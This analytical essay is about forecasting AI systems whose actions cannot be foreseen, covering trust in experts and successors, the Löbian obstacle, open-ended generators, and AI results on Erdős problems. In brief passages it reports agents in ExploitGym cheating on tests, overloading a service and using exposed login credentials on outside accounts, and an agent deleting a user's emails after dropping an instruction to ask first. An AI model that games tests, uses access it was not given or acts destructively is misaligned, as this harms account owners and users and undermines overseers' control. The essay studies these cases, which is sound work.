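A passenger can be 97 percent sure of reaching the airport on time without predicting what will happen along the way. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 routes that get him there go down a narrow street past a school. Optimization power is based on ranking outcomes by the system's own preferences, so all 1,000 routes count equally if the driver cares only about arriving. If the driver chose among them at random, he would pass the school 30 percent of the time.

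Suppose an accident closes the main road. Only ten of the sequences still arrive on time, and eight of those go past the school. A skilled driver will probably find one of the ten, so the passenger can still be fairly confident of catching his flight. But the chance of driving past the school has risen to 80 percent. He would hardly notice this change if he looked only at the forecast of whether he would arrive on time.

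Similarly, in ExploitGym, when a task was impossible through the permitted flaw, every remaining route to a passing score broke the rules. METR says this pushes agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Some of the consequences were unrelated to scores. On July 4, the volume of the agents' activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service. The Decoder reported that the agents also used exposed login details for four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face.

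A forecaster could not have predicted any of this just from knowing that the agents wanted to pass the test. Asking separately about side effects helps, but answering takes knowledge that predicting success did not require. The passenger could expect to catch his flight without knowing any of the streets, but to estimate the risk to the school he needs to know at least part of the map.

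## Handing decisions to a system whose choices cannot be foreseen

A passenger who gets into his friend's car expects to arrive, and he also lets his friend choose the route without knowing what it will be. The inequality about choosing after looking shows that this makes sense if the friend knows everything the passenger knows and uses it properly. Real experts fall short of that standard because they make mistakes and can be overconfident. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Deference Done Better* what a person must believe about a fallible expert before it is rational to give her "power of attorney" over a decision.

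### Letting a forecaster place the bet

*Local Trust*, an online essay about this theory, uses the example of a weather forecaster called Alice, who only ever gives four forecasts. Her client believes the following about them.

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often rain follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

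The client has not heard today's forecast, so his own probability of rain is 1/15 + 1/3 × 0.70 + 2/5 × 0.25 = 0.40.

Suppose someone offers him an even bet on rain. By his own estimate he would lose 0.20 per unit staked on average, so he refuses and gains 0. If he lets Alice decide, she accepts when her forecast is 75 or 100 percent, and his expected gain per unit staked is

1/15 × 1 + 1/3 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20.

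He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she will accept, so he has little idea what she will do. He still expects to be better off leaving the decision to her.

The same is true at other odds. The next table shows the client's expected gain from a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The last column gives his expected gain if he hears Alice's forecast and then decides for himself.

| Price of ticket | Client decides alone | Alice decides | Client decides after hearing her |
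|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $18 | $18 |
| $50 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $72 | $0 | $1.20 | $1.87 |

At a price of $72, Alice's overconfidence starts to cost him money, because she buys the ticket whenever her forecast is 75 percent, even though it is worth only $70 to him on those days. Her gains on days when she is certain of rain more than make up for this.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues call the condition behind these results *Total Trust*. It requires that, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

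E_client[X | E_expert[X] ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E_client and E_expert are the client's and the expert's estimates. If the client learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, his own estimate would become at least t.

For a yes-or-no question such as rain, the estimate is a probability. If the client learned that Alice's forecast was at least 75 percent, his probability of rain would rise from 40 to exactly 75 percent. If he learned that it was at least 25 percent, his probability would rise to 50 percent. When the trust covers only one question, learning that her forecast is at most some number must also put his probability at or below that number. If he learned that it was at most 25 percent, his probability would fall to 17 percent.

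This is enough for a single ticket. Alice buys only when she thinks the ticket is worth at least its price. If the client learned only that she had bought it, he would agree, so he expects her purchases to pay for themselves on average. If he learned only that she had refused it, he would agree that it was worth no more than its price, so he does not mind missing it.

Now suppose that rain followed only 65 percent of Alice's 75 percent forecasts. If the client learned that her forecast was at least 75 percent, he would then put the chance of rain at only 71 percent. If someone offered a ticket for $74, Alice would still buy it on those days, and the client would lose $1.27 on average by letting her decide.

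Dorst and colleagues prove the general result for cases with a finite number of possibilities. A client totally trusts an expert if and only if, in every decision he could face, he expects whatever option is best by her probabilities to do at least as well as any option he could pick himself. They also show that total trust is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as his own, by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

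The client's trust has to cover every quantity. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a similar kind of trust, covering only yes-or-no questions and their conditional versions, would be enough, but two of the co-authors found a counterexample by computer. In it, the client gives three possible states of the world probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states. He expects the bet to lose 0.26. The expert might hold any of three sets of opinions, but under each she expects the bet to gain at least 0.3, so she always accepts. He therefore learns nothing from her acceptance and would rather decide for himself, even though he trusts her on every yes-or-no question.

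### Trusting an expert without copying her

Philosophers have more often described deference with a principle called *Reflection*, under which the client adopts the expert's probabilities once he learns them. Alice's client instead moves to 70 percent when he hears "75 percent". He would rather use her probabilities than the 40 percent he started with, but he would do better still by correcting her forecast, as the $72 ticket shows.

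If he trusted Alice on every question, this gap would disappear. Imagine a $72 ticket that pays $100 if it rains, but is refunded unless Alice's forecast is 75 percent. When that is her forecast, she thinks the ticket is worth $75 and buys it for her client, who loses $2 on average. He trusts her with ordinary bets on rain, but not with this one, because it also depends on her forecast. Dorst and colleagues note that trusting an expert on everything is equivalent to Reflection when the expert is certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to.

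Reflection breaks down when experts are unsure that they are the ones to defer to, as many are. Suppose a client wants to defer to whichever of two forecasters, Ben and Carla, is better, and Ben thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he is. If the client learns that Ben is better, Reflection requires the client to adopt all of Ben's opinions, including the 80 percent, even though the client's probability that Ben is better should now be 100 percent. Total Trust avoids this problem because it requires only that the client move to the same side of a threshold as the expert.

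A popular fix, New Reflection, has the client adopt the opinions the expert would hold if she also learned that she was the expert. This avoids the contradiction but is too weak. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who always gives 80 percent to the wrong one of two possibilities. Anyone who learned which opinions were the expert's could work out the truth from them, and so could the expert if she learned that she was the expert. She therefore satisfies New Reflection, even though a client who let her bet for him would lose every time.

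### What the client takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the expert chooses according to the client's payoffs. If Alice earned a commission on every bet and always accepted, her client would lose 0.20 per unit staked on the even bet. If she wanted him to lose, she would accept only when her forecast was 25 or 0 percent, and he would lose 0.40. Her forecasts are equally accurate in all three cases, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the difference.

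An expert who wants to help may also be unable to determine the client's payoffs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare a very capable AI system trying to help a person to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's picture of the world may make no sense to the adult, who could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

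The theorem also concerns what the client should expect given his own beliefs, which may be wrong. If rain really followed only 40 percent of Alice's 75 percent forecasts, he would gain nothing by delegating the even bet, and at any lower rate he would lose. He can check this by keeping a record of her forecasts, but a record is less useful for a new system that will face decisions nobody has yet made.

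### Approving a successor

Someone who builds a system more capable than herself and lets it act has to approve all its future choices at once, though by Vinge's Principle she cannot foresee them all. According to Arbital, she must therefore approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will observe, what internal state it will be in or what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant call the ability to trust a successor system in this way *Vingean reflection*. They also apply the term to trusting one's future self. For example, a person visiting a new city plans the driving route but not each step, and trusts her future self to work out the rest.

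In the theory of such agents, this becomes a rule that the successor's actions may appear only in general statements. A designer cannot list what the successor will do in each situation, but she may be able to show that whatever it does, it will have checked that the action is safe. Deep Blue's programmers likewise knew its future moves only in general terms.

The usual mathematics of decision-making doesn't fit this situation well. Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a logically omniscient designer who knew its successor would act rationally would also know what it would do. An earlier result on self-modification is similarly limited because, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), it assumes that the agent can predict how changing itself would affect its future policy.

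### The Löbian obstacle

The first attempts to do without prediction used agents that reason by proof. Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal, and it is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof. Its argument would go like this:

1. Whatever the successor does, it will have proved that the action achieves the goal.
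2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The machine can derive the first step from the successor's design, but the second step is a problem. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, implies that for any statement P, if a system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a system that could prove that all its own proofs are reliable could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless.

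A consistent machine can therefore rely on the successor's proof of a statement only if it can prove the statement itself. To approve an action, it would have to check that particular action, which it can't do if it can't foresee the successor's choices. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The machine could approve a successor that used a weaker system of proof, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

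*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that approving a successor is harder for a machine than accepting a single judgement from it, because the machine has to affirm every judgement the successor might make. The paper suggests using the successor only as a theorem-proving assistant. This makes the problem manageable, but the machine then has to take every action itself.

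Other kinds of reasoning about knowledge face the same obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can make statements about their own reasoning. These logics underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

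### Putting things off forever

One response is to let the machine trust its successors without proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such agents tend to be consistent but untrustworthy, because they may put a task off forever, a problem known as the *procrastination paradox*.

Suppose a robot has to post a letter, and any day will do. On Monday, it reasons that it can safely wait, because Tuesday's version of itself will either post the letter or wait only after making sure that a later version will post it. On Tuesday, it reasons the same way about Wednesday. It never posts the letter, and it never finds evidence of a mistake, since there is always another day. If the letter were due by Friday, this reasoning would fail that day, so Thursday's version would have good reason to rely on Friday's.

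The robot says of its successor that "whatever it does, it will have made sure that someone posts the letter". Each version's assurance depends only on the next version's assurance, and never on the letter actually being posted, so the statement does not give a designer the guarantee it seems to offer. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that a successful theory must avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, and that results so far covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

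### What logical induction added

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggests that a machine might have well-founded confidence in its successor even though it cannot have proof. One participant in an online discussion has lost interest in the Löbian approach for this reason, and thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

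Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities act like market prices. The main requirement is that no betting strategy simple enough to describe and quick enough to compute can win unlimited money from the reasoner at limited risk.

Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that such a reasoner comes to trust its later opinions, in a sense close to Total Trust for a yes-or-no question. Suppose it gives a 10 percent probability to a claim about the result of a very long calculation. If it learned that it would give the claim more than 90 percent after thinking for longer, its present probability would rise to about 90 percent or more, even if it still didn't know what the calculation would show. If it lacked this trust, a trader could buy bets on the claim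 that counted only if the later probability was high, and then sell them at a profit.

This self-trust is approximate and becomes reliable only in the long run. A logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything" (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025, *Understanding Trust*). Trusting a later opinion also differs from trusting a later action, and connecting the two requires a theory of how the agent decides.

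### How far the results reach

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

If the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one huge calculation, one can easily prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has no later decisions to trust, and no realistic system could plan everything in advance. The main theorem therefore concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent does not know what it will do later, only that it will use the same decision rule. Under certain assumptions, it still never strictly prefers to modify itself.

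One assumption is that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might have to press a green or red button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. It can therefore end up pressing red twice and getting $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

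Demski and colleagues make an assumption about the value of later choices that they consider rather strong. If the best of an agent's possible later moves is worth 0.85 by the agent's own probabilities, then before comparing those moves the agent must expect "whichever move I choose" to be worth at least 0.85. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation" of the principle they are trying to respect. An observer who expects a strong player to win 90 percent of the time has similar knowledge, but she got it from the player's results. The theorem does not explain where the agent gets it.

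The theorem also allows each self-modification to change only one later response. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this restriction a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. They hoped to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but had not yet found a version that worked well with updateless decision theory.

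In an *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, rather than treating self-modification as a special kind of action that always works.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft posted online, tries to remove the strong assumption about the value of later choices. It lets the agent misjudge that value by some amount, and argues that the error does not grow through the proof and that, with learning, its average over time shrinks to zero. The draft still needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to one another or a requirement that the agent explore, and it does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Even if the proof is right, an average that shrinks to zero is a weak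 guarantee. An agent that made a serious error on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever would satisfy it, and even one of those errors could cause permanent harm.

Demski has since moved closer to the human case. His mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme (*Abram Demski*), describes a project that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when the first should trust the second.

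Engineers have tried testing each change to a system before approving it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that keeps its main model fixed and may change only a small add-on and the surrounding software. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test that stays valid however long testing continues. All the tests share a fixed error budget. For example, a 5 percent budget could cover an endless series of changes if the first used 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and so on, though later changes would need much stronger evidence. These tests can only select among behaviors that the fixed model already produces, so they do not address the harder case of a successor that can do things its predecessor could not.

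## How an open-ended generator differs from a chess player

Researchers in artificial life, who build software worlds in which simple programs compete and evolve, have argued for decades about what makes a process open-ended. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, list some of the proposals. One requires a system to keep evolving new forms rather than settle into an optimal state, and another requires that its complexity can increase indefinitely. The field has not agreed on a definition or a way to measure open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that covers any system, evolving or not, and depends on the observer.

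### Novelty and learnability

A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer predicts a later artifact X_T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong her prediction is. E stands for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
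- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts makes the later ones easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition. The observer soon learns what static is like, and after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second condition, because the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

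The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien who knows everything about flight finds nothing new in them. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the time span considered. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in simulated 3D worlds, showed fewer and fewer new abilities after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a horizon of one month.

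A very simple hypothetical generator also meets the definition. It writes integers, starting from 0, and a coin toss decides whether each new one is one more or one less than the last. The observer knows this rule, and her loss is the square of her error. Her best prediction of any later number is the latest one she has seen, and her expected loss *k* steps ahead is *k*. Numbers further ahead are therefore harder to predict, and each new number she sees makes later ones easier to predict.

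It seems odd to count a string of coin tosses as open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to the definition on similar grounds, because a system can keep producing new and learnable artifacts without getting better at anything. They instead define open-endedness by the information that improvement requires, measured as how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given level of reward on average. An environment is open-ended if, for some agent, the information required to earn its rewards keeps growing in proportion to time.

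The example amounts to an endless row of switches. Turning on a switch adds a hidden amount to the agent's reward. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 16 percent of switches are worth turning on. Suppose an agent has learned the exact values of the first 1,200. It will turn on about 190 of them and earn about 100 per round, give or take 9. An observer who knows only how the values are distributed can forecast that reward, but she can't identify any particular switch that is likely to be on.

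### What the definition leaves predictable

In chess, a weak observer is surer of the final result than of the next move, but an observer forecasting whole artifacts from an open-ended generator is surer of the next artifact than of later ones. The observer of the coin-toss generator can narrow the next number down to two possibilities, but her best guess at the 10,000th number after it has less than a 1 percent chance of being right.

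Yet she can be certain that a number 10,000 steps after 0 will be even, because each step switches the number between even and odd, and 10,000 is even. The loss in the definition concerns the whole artifact, so a function of the artifact, such as whether it is even, can remain perfectly predictable. Similarly, if a generator releases only proofs that a proof checker has accepted, anyone who trusts the checker can predict that the thousandth proof will be valid, even though nobody may have any idea what it will be about.

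In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of a Go program during training as artifacts. They count the sequence as open-ended for expert human players, who keep meeting surprising play that they can learn from. An oracle who already plays perfect Go, and who records only how often each version beats it, would never find any version novel. Changing what the observer tries to predict is enough to stop the same sequence from being open-ended.

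However, the definition doesn't guarantee that any useful function is predictable. If the coin-toss generator also repeated its last number a third of the time, it would be just as open-ended, but after about five steps the observer would know almost nothing about whether a number was odd or even. She could forecast this for the original generator because she knew a rule that always held.

She also needs to state the function before the artifacts exist. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) point out that checking is usually quick and decisive while the concepts and standards stay fixed. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails. Some inventions change the standards. The concept of entropy made new theories and experiments possible, and much of its value lay in questions that nobody could have asked before. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging such inventions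 the *verifier gap*. A forecast that 95 percent of a generator's ideas will pass today's tests may be correct and still miss the generator's most important idea.

### What a win forecast relies on

The forecast "the engine will win" relies on a fixed goal, a closed list of possible results, a clear end to the game and a record of similar games. How much of this also holds for an open-ended generator depends on how it selects its artifacts.

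Some generators work toward a fixed score. AlphaEvolve, for instance, keeps the programs that its evaluator rates highly. Others, such as MAP-Elites, fill a grid. A designer might choose two features, such as a program's length and memory use, and divide each into ten ranges to make a grid of 100 cells. The algorithm keeps the best program it has found for each cell.

The third kind seeks only novelty. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes how novelty search replaces the usual score with a measure of how unusual an artifact's behavior is:

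novelty of *x* = average distance from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours,

where the neighbours are the behaviors most similar to *x* among those the search already has. For a robot in a maze, the behavior might be the place where it stops. The search then favors robots that stop far from where others have stopped.

| What a win forecast uses | Chess engine | Fixed score | Grid | Novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
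| Fixed goal | Win the game | Raise the score | Raise the score in every cell | Differ from earlier artifacts |
| Closed list of results | Win, draw or loss | Target reached or not, once the observer names a target | Each cell full or empty | Only if the observer divides up the possible behaviors |
| Clear end | The rules provide one | The observer must set a deadline | The grid can fill up, but scores can still rise | The observer must set a deadline |
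| Record of similar tasks | Often very long | Useful for familiar problems, weak for unsolved ones | Earlier runs with the same grid | Earlier runs with the same behaviors |

Even novelty search has an aim of a sort, which somebody has to specify. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that the diversity it achieves depends on the practitioner's beliefs about which behaviors matter. If an observer knows that a search compares robots in a maze by where they stop, she can expect them to spread out across the maze. She has much less reason to expect one to stay at the exit, because *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) explains that novelty search cannot exploit the rewards it comes across. Novelty search also tends to get lost where nothing restricts the possible behaviors.

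A grid makes some forecasts easy for the observer. If the evaluator always gives the same program the same score, neither the number of filled cells nor the best score in any cell can fall, because the algorithm replaces a program only with a better one. She still doesn't know how fast either will rise.

*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines a process as open-ended if a person's set of possible propositions keeps gaining new members, so nobody can list every result in advance. But an observer can always make a closed list by sorting results into "passes the test" and "doesn't pass". Zhu and Van Roy prove that their row of switches remains open-ended by this definition even if each round can only succeed or fail, with the chance of success rising as the hidden amounts add up.

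The lack of an endpoint is a bigger problem, because no observation can refute a forecast like "It will find a better program eventually." Some generators do run out of new things to produce. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, will stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every course it can describe. That gives an observer some idea of what will happen in the very long run, but not when.

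I think a chess player's track record is the hardest thing to replace when predicting whether an open-ended generator will succeed. A chess engine starts its 51st game from the same position as its 50th, but a generator that beats the best known score on a problem must beat the new score to succeed again, so its past successes were on easier tasks than the one it now faces. A generator that works on many separate problems of similar difficulty is more like the chess engine, and an observer can reasonably treat its success rate on them as a kind of rating.

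### Can anyone control a creative system?

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can control the creativity of open-ended AI systems "productively and predictably". They distinguish the designer's goals, the incentives the search applies, and the goals the resulting agents develop. The first two are nearly the same when a designer trains a classifier, but in open-ended search the incentive is often a guess about what might lead somewhere interesting. The agents' goals can also differ from the incentives, as when biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced intelligent humans who invented birth control.

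Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on control. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers offer few confident recommendations, though they suspect that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that people could predict and use.

They also propose a good way to look for these regularities. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. Whatever the copies still have in common later was predictable, at least in principle, when they were made. Copies of the coin-toss generator would soon produce different numbers, but they would always match on whether the number was odd or even.

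Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Position*, which argues for putting safety before deployment. They write that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity". They argue that it lacks a stabilizing objective like the fixed reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives observers a basis for predicting that high-reward behavior is more likely than low-reward behavior.

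This is a fair description of novelty search, but Sheth and colleagues use the definition from Hughes and colleagues, which doesn't mention goals. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which trained to win at Go. An open-ended generator can therefore have the kind of fixed reward that Sheth and colleagues think makes prediction possible.

Sheth and colleagues also argue from the novelty condition that harmful artifacts are hard to foresee. They define risk as the expected value of *h*(X), the harm that an artifact X does, given what the observer knows. But harm can be predictable even when the artifact isn't, so the novelty condition alone doesn't make harm unpredictable. If odd numbers were harmful and even ones harmless, the observer of the coin-toss generator would know the harm of every future number. They acknowledge a similar gap when they discuss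 alignment with human values, where they say their conclusion doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

Their practical worry still holds despite this objection, because real generators seldom have a rule that they cannot break. They describe an AI agent that began deleting its user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. The agent had filled its working memory, and the software dropped the instruction when it condensed the contents. A forecast that the agent would always ask first would have depended on that instruction staying in memory.

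One suggested remedy is to limit how much each artifact may differ from the one before. This would give people more time to react, but it would not keep the generator near its starting point. The coin-toss generator moves by at most one per step, yet after 10,000 steps it is typically about 100 from where it began.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their example is the software ecosystem around OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days while its library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the ecosystem. These numbers show rapid growth and poor security together, but without a slower-growing library for comparison, they don't show that one caused the other, let alone that the trade-off is unavoidable.

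Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful. They picture people and AI systems learning from each other and building on each other's knowledge, and they see opportunities for safety methods in each of these processes. For example, designers might prefer systems that explain their discoveries to people, or let human feedback guide the search. They also say that a system whose artifacts people can no longer understand stops being open-ended for them, because it is no longer learnable. That is true by definition, but it doesn't protect anyone, because the system could keep producing artifacts after people stopped understanding them.

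The two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended systems are increasingly unpredictable by design, and that nobody yet knows how to direct one effectively toward an objective while keeping it open-ended. They also warn that the processes could go wrong together even if each were made safe on its own.

### Three things to forecast

In each forecast below, the observer chooses a deadline *T* at time *t*. She must also choose what to measure before she sees the later artifacts. Otherwise she could search thousands of features afterward and pick one that happened to behave as she expected.

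*Objective attainment* is whether the best artifact produced by the deadline reaches a target. With a score *s* and a target *c*, the observer forecasts the probability that

max(s(Xₜ₊₁), …, s(X_T)) ≥ c.

To predict how far the generator will get, an observer forecasts the highest value it will reach. The coin-toss generator, for example, has about a 32 percent chance of reaching 100 in its first 10,000 steps.

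*Direction* is how the artifacts shift along a feature *f*, such as program length. Let F(t) be the average of *f* over the latest *w* artifacts at time *t*. The observer forecasts

F(T) − F(t),

or just whether it will be positive. She could replace the average with another summary, such as the spread. For the coin-toss generator, with *f* as the number itself and *w* = 1, a rise and a fall are equally likely. If the coin came up heads 60 percent of the time and heads meant adding one, the generator would still be open-ended, but she could be almost certain of a rise of between 1,800 and 2,200 over 10,000 steps.

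*Aggregate effect* is what many artifacts add up to. If *g*(X) is the contribution of a single artifact, the observer forecasts a total such as

g(Xₜ₊₁) + … + g(X_T),

or the corresponding average or maximum. If *g* is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, the total is the number that pass. For the coin-toss generator, the number of even numbers in the next 10,000 is exactly 5,000. If *g* is the money a program saves, the total also depends on who uses the programs and for what, so a forecaster has to know about the world outside the generator as well.

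## Forecasting whether a generator reaches its objective

It is easiest to forecast whether a generator will reach its objective when it has a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an artifact after it exists. In a loop like AlphaEvolve's, the generator proposes an artifact, the verifier scores it or just accepts or rejects it, and a selection rule determines which artifacts to keep and build on. An observer may know how often proposals pass without being able to predict any of them.

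### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a success probability of *p* = 0.01 per try and *n* = 300 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 0.95. The observer should be nearly sure of a success, even though she expects each try to fail and may have no idea what the successful one will look like.

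The formula can greatly overstate how many problems will be solved if she applies it to many problems at once using their average *p*. Suppose a generator works on 100 problems. On half of them each try has a 2 percent chance of success, and on the other half it has none. The average is still 1 percent, but 300 tries at each problem will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so she should expect about 50 solutions instead of the 95 the formula gives. More tries cannot raise the expected share above one half. Even if every problem can be solved, the formula overstates the share solved when some problems are harder than others, because many of the successes are repeat solutions of the easy ones.

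Some problems are impossible to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions a set of open problems that each ask for a particular mathematical object, such as a graph or a polynomial. The set's makers estimate that 10 to 40 percent of the problems are unsolvable, since the object may not exist. A generator that may only try to prove a conjecture also cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. Computer scientists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, was true. In October 2026 OpenAI published what it says is a disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof holds, every attempt to prove the hypothesis had *p* = 0.

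Attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. A model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. In a loop that selects which proposals to keep, later proposals build on earlier ones, so the chance of success can rise as better starting points accumulate, or fall to almost zero if all the kept proposals build on an approach that cannot work.

### Sixty-eight open problems

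The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. In August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made them into a test. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

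Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money. The table counts every attempt at the problems Astra tried more than once.

| Problem | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others together | 172 | 0 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7 percent. If the problems had been equally hard, 192 attempts at that rate would have solved about 13 different problems, but Astra solved five. This comparison is rough because budgets and settings varied between attempts. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 also used only three distinct arguments.

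A forecaster can't tell from the 172 failures in the last row whether Astra had a small chance of solving each of those 56 problems or no chance at all. If its chance was 1 percent per attempt, it would still have failed all 172 times with probability 18 percent. Another 300 attempts at each problem would then solve about 53 of them, for around $5 million at $300 an attempt. If its chance was zero, spending the same money would solve none.

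They also concern only one model and one verifier, and a verifier can add a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because nobody had yet put one of the results it relied on into Lean. A generator may therefore have a good chance of finding an argument but almost no chance of producing a version the verifier accepts for $300.

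Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, including many that a new OpenAI model solved at once. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have been much lower. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Bloom's 68 were about a tenth of the 652 still open. At the old pace, one or two of them would have been solved by the end of October, even if they were no harder than the rest.

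### Forecasts of the 2026 results

The new model's solutions were among 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, all from a model it had not released to the public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one group for every 11 problems, but the ratio is only a rough success rate because OpenAI published what it judged significant, some results are partial, and many have not been independently checked.

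Nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. If so, the ratio reflects roughly one try per problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

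Knowing how many problems the model tried was a real improvement on earlier evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about that evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Other work in 2026 also reports success rates on open problems out of a known total. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested models on 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives results for 49 problems that specialists submitted to Epoch. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used 87 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study shapes.

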